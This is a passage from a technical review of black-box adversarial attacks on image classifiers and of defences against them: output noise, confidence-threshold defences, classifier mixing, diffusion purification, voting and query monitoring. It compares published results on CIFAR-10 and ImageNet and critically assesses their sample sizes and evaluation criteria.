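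Very little output noise can disturb fine probes. On CIFAR-10, a typical HopSkipJump probe moves the image about 0.000006 across the boundary. If confidence changed as steeply as it does on the two-pixel classifier, one class would lead by 0.000015. Output noise with a sigma of 0.0001 would then make the model return the wrong label 46% of the time.

*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) tested three targeted label-only attacks. The table gives their success rates in percent. Label-only NES sends many random variations of an image and uses the share that get the target label in place of a score.

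| Images and attack | No noise | Sigma 0.0001 | Sigma 0.001 | Sigma 0.01 | Sigma 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OPT | 81 | 35 | 33 | 25 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT | 81 | 39 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet, label-only NES | 90 | 85 | 45 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet, OPT | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| ImageNet, Sign-OPT | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Label-only NES withstands small noise best, probably because its random variations are spread more widely and more of them land where one class scores well above the others. The ImageNet rates for OPT and Sign-OPT are all multiples of 10, which suggests a very small sample. Clean accuracy hardly changed up to a sigma of 0.02.

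In their tests of score-based attacks, Aithal and Li restored the original top class whenever the noise changed it. This step leaves clean accuracy unchanged, but it would give no protection against a label-only attacker, so they left the step out of the tests above. Park and colleagues tested output noise against score-based attacks and a white-box attack, but not against label-only attacks.

### Boundary Defense

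Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, restrict the noise to uncertain answers. Their defence has two settings, a confidence threshold theta, which plays the role of tau, and the output noise sigma. For each query, it does the following:

1. Compute the class probabilities as usual.
2. If the highest one is above theta, return the answer unchanged.
3. Otherwise, add independent Gaussian noise to every probability and return the class that now has the highest value.

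To choose theta, Aithal and Li use a simple model of the probabilities. For a thousand classes, it in effect gives the strongest wrong class about half of the probability not assigned to the true class. If the true class has probability s, the classifier is right only when s exceeds (1 − s)/2, that is, when s is above one third. They conclude that a threshold of up to 0.32 alters only answers that were already wrong. Real networks don't follow this split so closely, and a true class with a probability of 0.25 still wins if the rest is spread thinly across hundreds of other classes. In the ImageNet tests, a theta of 0.3 with a sigma of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on a ResNet-50 and 1.5 points on Inception-v3, so the defence changed some answers that had been right.

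Adding noise to every answer lowered ImageNet accuracy by up to 5 points. On MNIST and on an accurate CIFAR-10 network, accuracy hardly fell at any threshold, so limiting the noise to inputs near the boundary had almost no accuracy loss to prevent. The number of classes probably explains the difference. The largest of a thousand noise values with a sigma of 0.1 is typically about 0.32, so a class with almost no probability can overtake a top class at 0.3. With ten classes, the largest noise value among the other nine is typically about 0.15.

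The table shows the percentage of images on which targeted attacks succeeded, with a sigma of 0.1. The lower and higher thresholds are 0.5 and 0.7 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 and 0.3 for ImageNet. For comparison, the table includes SimBA, a score-based attack that changes the image along one random direction at a time.

| Images and attack | No defence | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
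| MNIST, Sign-OPT | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 100 | 17 | 9 |
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 100 | 38 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 100 | 18 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, SimBA (scores) | 97 | 23 | 15 |
| ImageNet, Sign-OPT | 100 | 14 | 0 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 100 | 34 | 0 |
| ImageNet, SimBA (scores) | 97 | 6 | 2 |

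Aithal and Li remark that the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump did better on small images. The number of classes may matter as much as image size. With ten classes, noise near a tie often produces one of the two tied labels, which still carries some information. With a thousand classes, it frequently produces an unrelated label, which a targeted attacker can only read as "not the target".

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the same noise hinders it less. On ImageNet, SimBA's untargeted version still succeeded on 96% of images with a theta of 0.3, and stopping it required a theta of 0.4. The Square attack succeeded on 30% of images at that threshold and 15% at 0.6, where the defence lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

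The success rates for targeted attacks are hard to interpret because they include no limit on distance. A targeted label-only attack starts from an image of the target class, so an attacker who never moved would succeed every time. A rate of zero therefore means that the attack software lost the target label during its search. It doesn't show that the attacker could not have found an adversarial example close to the original. The same criterion makes the defence look far better than six hardened CIFAR-10 networks, against which HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT succeeded every time. The distances of the successful images are more informative. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT's median l2 distance rose from about 0.2 to 4.4 at the lower threshold, while HopSkipJump's stayed at about 2.8 in the few runs that succeeded despite the noise.

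Aithal and Li also gave attackers more queries and different step sizes, but success rates barely changed. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded on 3% of images with a limit of 10,000 queries and on 4% with a limit of 100 million. An attack designed for unreliable labels would have been a harder test of the defence, because standard HopSkipJump treats every label it receives as correct, regardless of its query limit.

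### Switching an existing defence on and off

Zimmer and colleagues turn the threshold into a general rule that works with any defence applied when a query arrives. If f is the ordinary classifier and f_D is the same classifier with defence D, the combined classifier is

F(x) = f_D(x) if the highest probability in f(x) is below tau, and f(x) otherwise

The defence never activates when the confidence threshold tau is 0, and practically always activates when it is 1. The operator doesn't need to retrain the network, but a low-confidence query takes two passes through it, one to measure confidence and one to produce the defended answer.

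They tried three defences for D. The first is Random Noise Defense, the input noise described in the previous section. The second crops the image at random and enlarges it back to its original size. The third is JPEG compression, which removes fine detail and always gives the same output for the same image.

Because modern networks are often overconfident, Zimmer and colleagues first calibrate them by temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. This leaves every predicted label unchanged and lowers confidence if T is above 1. To choose T, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and minimise the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of images in the bin. After calibration, about 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

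The best threshold can differ between calibrated and uncalibrated networks by more than the slight amount Zimmer and colleagues expect. With two classes, a confidence of 0.94 falls to 0.8 when the scores are divided by a temperature T of 2. Multiplying all the scores of a two-pixel classifier by 10 would narrow the band covered by a threshold tau of 0.8 from 0.277 to 0.028 on each side of the decision boundary. An operator who copies a threshold from one network to another may therefore protect a much narrower band than intended.

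### Confidence during a binary search

Zimmer and colleagues state that the model's highest class probability is at most 1/2 during the binary search of a label-only attack. For their proof, they assume that along the line between an image of the original class and one of the target class, one class's probability falls in a smooth S-shape while the other's rises. They also assume that the remaining classes share a small probability ρ. The two curves must cross somewhere, and at that point both classes have a probability of (1 − ρ)/2, which cannot exceed 1/2.

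This proves that the line contains a low-confidence point, but a binary search also tests points elsewhere on the line. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Zimmer and colleagues illustrate a search between a cat and a bird. The probability of "cat" is 0.690 at step 5 and 0.571 at step 8, both above 1/2. The two classes are nearly tied only at step 15, at 0.441 and 0.440.

The two-pixel classifier behaves the same way. In the search between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0), its confidence is 65% at the first point tested, 55% at the next two, and 50% at the fourth, which is on the boundary. With only two classes, confidence cannot fall below 50%, so a threshold of 0.5 would never activate the defence.

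The argument for conditional defence still holds after this correction, because a search ends near a tie and the probes that follow stay close to it. But the threshold, tau, has to be high enough to cover a useful band around the tie. If two classes hold nearly all the probability, a tau of 0.5 covers almost nothing, and the attacker can find the boundary without interference from the defence. If many classes share the probability, as often happens with heavily distorted ImageNet images, a much lower threshold may be enough.

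### PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10

The main test of conditional input noise used PopSkipJump, the version of HopSkipJump built for classifiers whose labels vary randomly. The attack was untargeted, with an l2 limit of 3 and 20,000 queries per image. Zimmer and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but robust accuracy on 100 images that the undefended network classified correctly, so robust accuracy can be higher than clean accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

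| Threshold | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never on) | 95 / 47 | 95 / 47 | 95 / 47 | 95 / 47 |
| 0.5 | 95 / 51 | 95 / 44 | 95 / 44 | 94 / 47 |
| 0.8 | 94 / 57 | 94 / 59 | 93 / 51 | 93 / 50 |
| 0.9 | 94 / 56 | 93 / 54 | 92 / 54 | 91 / 49 |
| 0.97 | 94 / 62 | 87 / 64 | 82 / 54 | 73 / 47 |
| 1 (always on) | 94 / 53 | 82 / 71 | 65 / 60 | 36 / 33 |

With noise of 0.05, lowering the threshold tau from 1 to 0.8 raises clean accuracy from 82% to 94% but reduces robust accuracy from 71% to 59%. A threshold is worthwhile only if constant noise noticeably lowers clean accuracy. With noise of 0.02, it lowers clean accuracy by only one point, so there is little to gain from a threshold.

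The large gain in clean accuracy at 0.05 is surprising if confidence measures distance from the boundary. On the two-pixel classifier, an image with 80% confidence lies more than five standard deviations of this noise from the boundary, so the noise would almost never change its label, and removing the noise would barely affect accuracy. On the real network, constant noise lowers clean accuracy by 13 points. About 10 of those points come from images with a confidence between 0.9 and 0.99, since clean accuracy is 93% at a tau of 0.9 and 83% at 0.99. Many high-confidence images are therefore sensitive to noise, and the threshold preserves clean accuracy by not adding noise to them.

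Above a certain strength, constant noise lowers both clean and robust accuracy. At 0.07, clean accuracy is 65% and robust accuracy is 60%, both below the results for 0.05. The noise itself seems to cause most of this loss. Even without an attack, the network keeps about 68% of its original 95% accuracy, so it would misclassify roughly a third of the images it used to get right. At 0.1, it keeps only 38% of its original accuracy, and robust accuracy is 33%.

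Zimmer and colleagues point out that conditional noise can come within one point of the 60% robust accuracy that constant noise achieves at 0.07, while keeping 29 points more clean accuracy. The comparison overstates the conditional defence's advantage, because constant noise has higher robust and clean accuracy at 0.05 than at 0.07.

### Which differences survive the small sample

A robust accuracy near 50% measured on 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way. The interval for the difference between two settings is about 13 or 14 points either way if the samples are independent. Testing both settings on the same images could narrow it, but calculating that interval requires per-image results.

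| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise 0.05 and no defence | 71 and 47 | 24 | ±13 |
| Noise 0.05 with tau 0.8 and no defence | 59 and 47 | 12 | ±14 |
| Constant noise 0.05 and the same noise with tau 0.8 | 71 and 59 | 12 | ±13 |
| Constant noise 0.05 and constant noise 0.07 | 71 and 60 | 11 | ±13 |
| Constant noise 0.05 and constant noise 0.1 | 71 and 33 | 38 | ±13 |
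| Noise 0.02 with tau 0.97 and constant noise 0.02 | 62 and 53 | 9 | ±14 |

Only the first and fifth differences are clearly larger than chance could explain. Constant noise of 0.05 protects the network, and constant noise of 0.1 is much worse. The clean accuracies come from 10,000 images and are reliable to within a point, so the 12 points that a tau of 0.8 recovers are real. The amount of protection that remains at that threshold is uncertain. Even the undefended network's robust accuracy differed between two sets of PopSkipJump runs, at 47% in one and 41% in the other.

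Averaging over all six noise strengths that Zimmer and colleagues tried gives a steadier estimate. Mean robust accuracy is 47% at a tau of 0.5, which is no better than having no defence, and about 53% at 0.8, which suggests a modest gain. The result at 0.5 is expected if that threshold covers almost none of the band around a tie.

The attack also seems weak. PopSkipJump failed on 47% of images with no defence in place, even though the l2 limit of 3 is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Ordinary HopSkipJump had reached a median distance of 0.13 with the same number of queries on another CIFAR-10 network. A better-tuned attack might lower every robust accuracy in the table, possibly by different amounts.

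### Results on other images and defences

The clearest support for this argument comes from CIFAR-100. The undefended network had 60% clean accuracy and 15% robust accuracy against PopSkipJump. Noise of 0.02 with a threshold (tau) of 0.8 gave 59% and 33%, a robust gain of 18 points with an interval of about 12. With noise of 0.05, the same threshold gave 53% and 38%, while constant noise gave 46% and 46%. Clean accuracy was 7 points higher with the threshold than with constant noise, and robust accuracy was 8 points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

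The ImageNet test with PopSkipJump provides almost no evidence about the defence, because the attack rarely succeeded even without it. With an l2 limit of 21 and 40,000 queries, the undefended network kept 97% robust accuracy. Constant noise reduced this to 91% at a strength of 0.05 and 79% at 0.1. Zimmer and colleagues explain that noise flips labels more easily when there are many classes, which helps an untargeted attacker. Errors that occur without an attack account for most of the drop, since clean accuracy fell from 81% to 76% and 68% at these strengths, or to 94% and 84% of its original value.

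SurFree was a more effective attack on ImageNet, cutting the undefended network's robust accuracy to 61%. JPEG compression with a tau of 0.3 raised this to between 76% and 82% at all seven compression levels, with clean accuracy of 79% or 80%. Constant compression did about as well at its mildest level, with 78% on both measures, but at its strongest level it gave 56% clean and 48% robust accuracy. The choice of compression level therefore mattered much less with the threshold.

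The JPEG results are erratic on the smaller images. With mild compression on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 79%, 47%, 90%, 51% and 94% at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Sampling error can't explain swings of 40 points. SurFree may stall on some runs for reasons unrelated to the threshold, so a single high figure among these results is weak evidence for any setting.

For CIFAR-10, Zimmer and colleagues found the best threshold to be 0.8 with noise, 0.7 with random cropping and 0.97 with JPEG compression. They tested the two random defences only against PopSkipJump and JPEG only against SurFree, so their experiments cannot separate the attack's effect on the best threshold from the defence's.

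### Attackers who can avoid low confidence

A conditional defence works only if the attacker sends low-confidence queries. An attacker with access to gradients can run the whole search on his own copy of the model, with the defence removed, and submit only the finished image. In the 2020 panda experiment, for example, the model assigned the wrong class a probability of nearly 100% on images made with PGD. That confidence is above any practical threshold, so the defence stays off and the classifier returns the wrong label. Constant noise would at least disturb the image slightly.

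Transfer-based attackers have the same advantage if their images reach high confidence on the target model. Aithal and Li leave such attacks to future work. Score-based attackers must query the target, but they can see its confidence and may be able to steer around the protected band. For this reason, Zimmer and colleagues consider their method best suited to defending against label-only attacks.

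A label-only attacker can also make the final image more reliable by moving it further past the boundary, though this takes a larger perturbation. On the two-pixel classifier, reaching the boundary takes a perturbation of at least 0.2, and leaving the band for a tau of 0.8 takes at least 0.477. But the attacker can stop inside the band. With input noise of 0.05, an image 0.1 past the boundary keeps its wrong label about 98% of the time, and reaching it takes a perturbation of only 0.3.

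## The case for reweighting the parts of a combined defence

Many defences combine several parts, such as a filter that cleans each image, two classifiers that share the decision, and a monitor that looks for suspicious queries. Each part disrupts something an attacker relies on, so its value depends on the attacker. Distorting confidence scores does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels, and a monitor does nothing against one who sends a single finished image. Supporters of reweighting conclude that an operator who expects label-only attacks should rely more on the parts that can affect the label.

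### Defences that change only the scores

AAA (adversarial attack on attackers), published in 2022, adjusts a classifier's scores so that a score-based attacker who compares them moves in the wrong direction, but it leaves the top label unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues found that it works well against score-based attacks.

A label-only attacker gets the same answers with AAA as without it. If he also makes the same random choices, he sends the same queries and ends with the same adversarial image. In tests with the label-only attack SignFlip, AAA barely changed robust accuracy, which went from 20.5% without a defence to 20.4% with AAA for a ResNet-50, and from 6.4% to 5.7% for VGG19. On 1,000 images, these are differences of one image and seven. Input noise, which can change the label, had stopped SignFlip on most images.

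The same reasoning applies to any defence that alters the scores but never changes the top label. The operator need not remove such a defence, but does need another one as well. AAA, for example, left clean accuracy practically unchanged, so removing it would recover no accuracy that could be given up to strengthen another part.

### How much weight a robust model needs

The weights matter more when two classifiers share one output. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average the probabilities of an accurate network and a robust one:

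mixture = (1 − alpha) × accurate network + alpha × robust network

Both networks are already trained, so the operator can change alpha without retraining them. The smallest safe alpha follows from the worst case, in which an attack completely fools the accurate network.

1. The accurate network gives some wrong class a probability of 1 and the true class a probability of 0.
2. The robust network still prefers the true class. Its lead, m, is the probability it gives the true class minus the probability it gives the wrong one.
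3. The wrong class gains 1 − alpha from the accurate network, and the true class gains alpha × m from the robust one.
4. The true class therefore stays level or ahead if alpha × m is at least 1 − alpha, which means that alpha must be at least 1/(1 + m).

What Bai and colleagues call the margin, m, is a difference between two probabilities, not a distance from the decision boundary. They show that no smaller alpha is safe in general, because the accurate network can be wrong with arbitrarily high confidence. The table gives the smallest safe alpha for some example leads.

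| Robust network's lead, m | Smallest safe alpha |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |

The argument for reweighting is that label-only attacks often end with larger perturbations, which reduce the robust network's lead. In a hypothetical case where the lead is 0.6 under a gradient-based attack and 0.2 under a label-only one, the operator would have to raise alpha from 0.63 to 0.83. Bai and colleagues measured leads only under PGD.

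One of Bai and colleagues' results does support the first half of this argument. When the robust network used randomised smoothing, the mixture certified fewer images than a smoothed network with the same clean accuracy. They suggest that smoothed networks can stay correct under large perturbations but with low confidence, which makes them poorly suited to a mixture.

The second half is weaker, because a large perturbation can still reduce the lead only slightly if it is badly aimed. Within a fixed perturbation limit, an attacker with useful gradients should be able to reduce the lead at least as much as one who sees only labels. An alpha high enough for the gradient-based attacker is then high enough for both. The operator needs a higher alpha only if label-only attackers exceed the limit he assumed when he chose alpha.

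Bai and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every attacker. If m₀ is the robust network's lead on the original image, no perturbation shorter than

(m₀ − (1 − alpha)/alpha) / S

can change the mixture's label. S is the fastest rate at which the true class can lose probability as the image moves, plus the fastest rate at which a rival can gain it. For a network smoothed with a sigma of 0.5, S is about 3.2 per unit of l2 distance. With a lead of 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.07 at an alpha of 0.6, 0.20 at 0.8 and 0.28 at 1. An operator who wants protection against larger perturbations does need a higher alpha, but the formula contains nothing about how the attacker found the perturbation.

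The worst case may also be too pessimistic. If the accurate network puts the wrong class ahead by only w, an alpha of w/(w + m) is enough. When w and m are both 0.2, the required alpha is 0.5 instead of 0.83. An image just past the accurate network's boundary has a w close to zero, so almost any alpha corrects it. But an attacker who queries the mixture continues until the mixture's label changes, and by then w is large enough to outweigh the robust network.

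### What the extra weight costs

Bai and colleagues tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. They attacked it with 20-step PGD, limiting perturbations to 8/255. When alpha passed 0.5, accuracy under attack rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the adversarially trained network achieved alone, while clean accuracy fell only slowly.

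The robust network's large leads explain the sudden rise. On attacked images that it classified correctly, its lead averaged 0.77, with a median of 0.93. By the formula, a lead of 0.93 is enough once alpha reaches 0.52, so half of these images are safe almost as soon as the robust network has the larger share.

The networks' leads on clean images limit how far the operator can raise alpha without losing clean accuracy. The robust network's lead averages 0.43 when it misclassifies a clean image, and the accurate network's averages 0.98 when it is right. If the true class is the robust network's second choice, the accurate network can correct a typical mistake as long as alpha is below 0.69. At an alpha of 0.83, it can correct only mistakes with a lead below 0.2, which are fewer than half because the median lead is 0.38. Raising alpha from 0.63 to 0.83 would thus lose much of the clean accuracy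 that the accurate network provides.

The best weight depended on the attack in these experiments, even though every attack used gradients. Accuracy rose with alpha when Bai and colleagues attacked the whole mixture or computed the perturbation on the accurate network alone, but it fell when they computed the perturbation on the robust network alone. An operator who tuned alpha to attacks on the robust network would choose a low value, leaving the mixture vulnerable to the other two attacks.

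A fixed weight gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than weights that varied from image to image according to the size of the networks' gradients. Averaging probabilities also worked better than averaging raw scores. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a fooled network can contribute at most 1 − alpha to the average, whereas raw scores have no upper limit.

None of these tests included a label-only attack. To a label-only attacker, the mixture is a single classifier with one decision boundary, and it always gives the same label to the same image, so mixing does not mislead the attacker. A higher alpha helps against this attack only if it moves the boundary farther from the original image.

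### Cleaning the image first

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. DiffPure (2022) does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images step by step. DiffPure adds random noise to the image over a number of forward steps, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The added noise obscures both the perturbation and fine detail, so the model has to estimate the lost detail. The number of forward steps sets the strength of the cleaning.

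In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the drawbacks of stronger cleaning on CIFAR-10. They attacked DiffPure using PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, computing gradients through the entire cleaning process and averaging them over random draws.

| Forward steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.4 | 42.2 |
| 110 | 91.2 | 43.8 |
| 120 | 91.0 | 44.5 |
| 130 | 89.8 | 47.9 |
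| 140 | 89.5 | 48.4 |
| 150 | 87.9 | 49.0 |

Going from 100 to 150 steps raises robust accuracy by about 7 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points. With a sample of 512 images, the gain is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but robust accuracy rose with every increase in strength.

A better-trained cleaner can achieve the same gain with fewer forward steps and less loss of clean accuracy. DiffPure's diffusion model is trained only to restore noisy versions of ordinary images. In ADBM, Li and colleagues continue the training with noisy versions of adversarial images, so that the model learns to remove the perturbation along with the noise. At 100 forward steps, ADBM reached 47.7% robust accuracy and 91.9% clean accuracy. DiffPure needed 130 steps to reach the same robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was then two points lower.

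Li and colleagues also ran RayS, a label-only attack, with 5,000 search steps and the same limit. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with those of white-box attacks. For the adversarially trained network, the white-box attack was AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. For the purifiers, it was PGD with averaged gradients, which Li and colleagues found stronger against random defences.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | RayS | White-box attack |
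|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 93.3 | 81.9 | 70.7 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 90.9 | 42.2 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 91.3 | 47.7 |

The best evidence for reweighting is that adversarial training does 23 points better than ADBM against an attacker with gradients but 9 points worse against RayS. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, RayS reduced the accuracy of the best adversarially trained network to 75.2% but left ADBM at 93.2%, almost equal to its clean accuracy. An operator who could choose only one of these defences and knew that attackers saw only labels would have good reason to choose purification.

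However, the results don't support stronger cleaning. RayS already fails almost completely against the weakest setting in the table of forward steps, so more steps would lower clean accuracy and add almost no protection. Stronger cleaning might be worthwhile against attackers who exceed the 8/255 limit, but this test doesn't cover them.

RayS may also have failed because of the purifiers' randomness rather than their cleaning. DiffPure and ADBM add new noise to every query, so an image near the boundary can get different labels on different tries, and RayS abandons a direction after one unfavourable answer. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the purifier, and they didn't adapt RayS to random labels. There is reason for caution about the RayS result because DiffPure's robust accuracy under gradient-based attacks fell from 71.3% in its original evaluation to 51.1%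 under a later attack and 45.8% under the one Li and colleagues built.

The speed of these purifiers limits how widely an operator can use them. The original DiffPure took 4.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a consumer graphics card, because it removed the noise in 100 steps. Five steps take 0.25 seconds, and one step takes 0.06. ADBM lost only two points of robust accuracy when Li and colleagues cut its steps from five to one.

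### Cleaners that always do the same thing

A larger perturbation does not always need stronger cleaning. Suppose a cleaner removes 10% of any perturbation to the two-pixel classifier's input. It restores the correct label of the earlier label-only image, which lies on the boundary. The earlier PGD image has a slightly smaller perturbation but lies well past the boundary, so its label is still wrong after cleaning.

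This advantage disappears if the attacker sends queries through the cleaner, because a cleaner that always treats a given image the same way becomes part of the classifier under attack. The attacker then continues until the cleaned image gets a wrong label, which takes a perturbation of 0.278 instead of 0.25.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PuriDefense*, make this argument for purifiers in general. They show that a fixed purifier can even speed up a score-based attack. Their bound on the number of queries is proportional to the fifth power of the purifier's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change relative to a change in its input. A purifier with a constant of 0.8, which brings similar images closer together, would cut the bound to about a third.

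PuriDefense uses a pool of small purifiers. It divides each image into patches and sends each patch to a randomly chosen purifier, which rebuilds every pixel from its surroundings. Adding purifiers barely changes the computation per image, because each patch goes through only one.

The randomness increases the number of queries in the bound. For purifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the factor is

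(1 + 2v/p)²

where v is the greatest distance between the outputs of two purifiers for the same image and p is the typical length of the attacker's probes. If v equals p, the attacker needs 9 times as many queries. If v is ten times p, he needs 441 times as many. As with input noise, an attacker can reduce the factor by using wider probes. Guo and colleagues could not measure v and assume that it grows with the number of purifiers. They proved the result for score-based attacks and expect it to carry over to label-only attacks, which use similar search methods.

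CIFAR-10 defences were tested against two label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack with an l2 limit of 1.0 and HopSkipJump with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The tests used 1,000 images and 2,500 queries. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and includes the score-based Square attack for comparison. DISCO, used here without randomness, is a purifier of the same general type as those in PuriDefense.

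| Defence | Clean accuracy | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Square (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 60.0 | 72.6 | 0.9 |
| Blurring filter | 76.4 | 39.8 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Input noise | 77.1 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 86.3 | 66.0 | 81.7 | 2.1 |
| PuriDefense | 84.1 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 67.8 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 67.3 |

The HopSkipJump column is little help in judging the defences, because even the undefended network kept 72.6% accuracy under that attack. The Boundary Attack results are more useful and fit the argument about randomness, since DISCO lost 20 points while PuriDefense and input noise each lost about one. Adversarial training also lost about one point, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than PuriDefense's, so this test gives no reason to prefer purification to a robust network. ADBM's large advantage came from a stronger label-only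 attack and a much larger cleaner.

### Votes and confident examples

Another way to combine parts is to let several altered copies of an image vote on its label. Dean and Sarkar (2022), in *A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a system for CIFAR-10:

1. The network classifies the original image.
2. The system smooths the image and makes ten copies, one for each class.
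3. It changes each copy slightly, so that the network's internal features for that copy resemble those for a training image from the corresponding class.
4. The network classifies the ten copies.
5. If enough copies agree on the same new label, the system returns that label. Otherwise it keeps the original one.

The required number of votes acts as a weight, since lowering it gives the copies more influence. Dean and Sarkar chose three votes for an ordinary network and nine for an adversarially trained one, based on 400 validation images.

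They tested the system only with gradient-based attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack was the most revealing because it has a confidence setting. At 0, the attack stops just past the boundary, and at 5 it continues until the wrong class's raw score is well ahead. The table shows accuracy in percent for the adversarially trained network. The middle column covers attacks that ignored the vote and targeted the network alone, and the last column covers attacks on the whole system.

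| Attack | Network without vote | With vote, attack on network | With vote, attack on system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner, confidence 0 | 8.0 | 51.6 | 77.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner, confidence 5 | 64.0 | 61.2 | 46.9 |
| Basic iterative method, 8/255 | 38.6 | 41.4 | 40.4 |

The vote helps greatly against examples just past the boundary. Changing the copies in ten different directions pushes many of them back to the correct side. Against confident examples, the vote lowers accuracy from 64.0% to 46.9% when the attacker targets the whole system. Dean and Sarkar suspect that the changes to the copies amplify a strong perturbation. (The network alone did better against confident examples than against weak ones, presumably because the attack had only 20 iterations and often failed to reach the required confidence.)

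The highest figures in the last column are too favourable. An attacker who knows about the vote can still attack the network alone, and this worked better for both DeepFool and the weaker Carlini and Wagner attack. Accuracy against them is therefore at most 46.1% and 51.6%, which is still a large improvement on 0% and 8%.

The results that favour giving the vote more influence come from images that the attacker finished on the network alone or with approximate gradients. They seem to apply to label-only attacks because those usually stop at the boundary, but a label-only attacker who queries the deployed system gets the label after the vote, so he finds the boundary of the whole system. Any image he finishes has already survived at least one vote. The copies involve some randomness, which could disturb his search, but Dean and Sarkar didn't test this.

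### Monitoring queries

Query monitoring is the part whose value changes most with the type of attack. Blacklight (2022) checks each new query against earlier ones for suspicious similarity. Label-only attacks are an obvious target because probes around one boundary point, such as HopSkipJump's, are almost identical. PredCoin is more specialised and is designed to recognise the queries that label-only attacks use to estimate a direction and make the answers to them uncertain.

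A monitor has no series of queries to compare if the attacker searches on his own copy of the model, or on a substitute, and sends only the finished image. An operator should therefore not count monitoring as a defence when estimating robustness against such attackers, however well it detects label-only searches. Attackers who know about such monitors have also made them less effective by changing how they choose and space their queries.

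### Parts that don't compete

Reweighting involves a trade-off only if one part has to lose influence when another gains it. This happens when two networks share one output, since their weights must add up to 1. An operator who puts a cleaner in front of a robust network, or adds noise inside one, can use both parts at full strength, and the drawback is any loss of clean accuracy and speed.

Combining parts in this way has worked well against score-based attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested random feature noise and adversarial training, separately and together, on a small CIFAR-10 network, with 1,000 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

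| Attack | Adversarial training | Feature noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 32.5 | 37.6 | 77.8 |
| NES | 67.6 | 44.1 | 80.6 |
| SignHunt | 31.7 | 41.7 | 67.0 |

Adversarial training was the better single defence against NES, while feature noise was better against the other two attacks. An operator choosing only one would need to know which attack to expect. Combining the two gave higher robust accuracy against all three attacks than either defence alone.

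PuriDefense gives a similar result. Placing it in front of an adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy against Square from 67.3% to 78.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points. Against the two label-only attacks, the combination did no better than adversarial training alone, but there was little left to gain because those attacks had lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than two points.

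The purification and voting experiments also used the same settings against different attacks. Li and colleagues used 100 forward steps on CIFAR-10 for both RayS and the white-box attacks, and changed to 150 only for datasets with larger images. Dean and Sarkar varied the number of votes by network but not by attack.

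## The case that settings matter less than the underlying model

Sceptics argue that noise strengths, thresholds and weights mainly change how many queries an attacker needs. If the underlying classifier's decision boundary lies close to ordinary images, a patient attacker will find adversarial examples whatever the settings. On this view, an operator gains more from a base model with a boundary farther from those images than from tuning the defence.

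The argument is clearest for a defence that does not move the decision boundary. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examined one that raises the classifier's confidence in whatever it already predicts. This flattens the loss, which hinders PGD and score-based attacks, but it changes no labels. Accuracy in earlier tests with label-only attacks was 86.0% both with and without the defence, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. The paper's re-evaluation reduced it to 66.6%, again both with and without the defence.

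Random noise is a harder case for the sceptics because it does change labels. They have to show that an attacker can still find the boundary, and their main evidence is PopSkipJump.

### How PopSkipJump reads noisy labels

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers that may give the same image different labels on different tries. It keeps HopSkipJump's rounds but changes how the attack finds the boundary and how many queries it sends.

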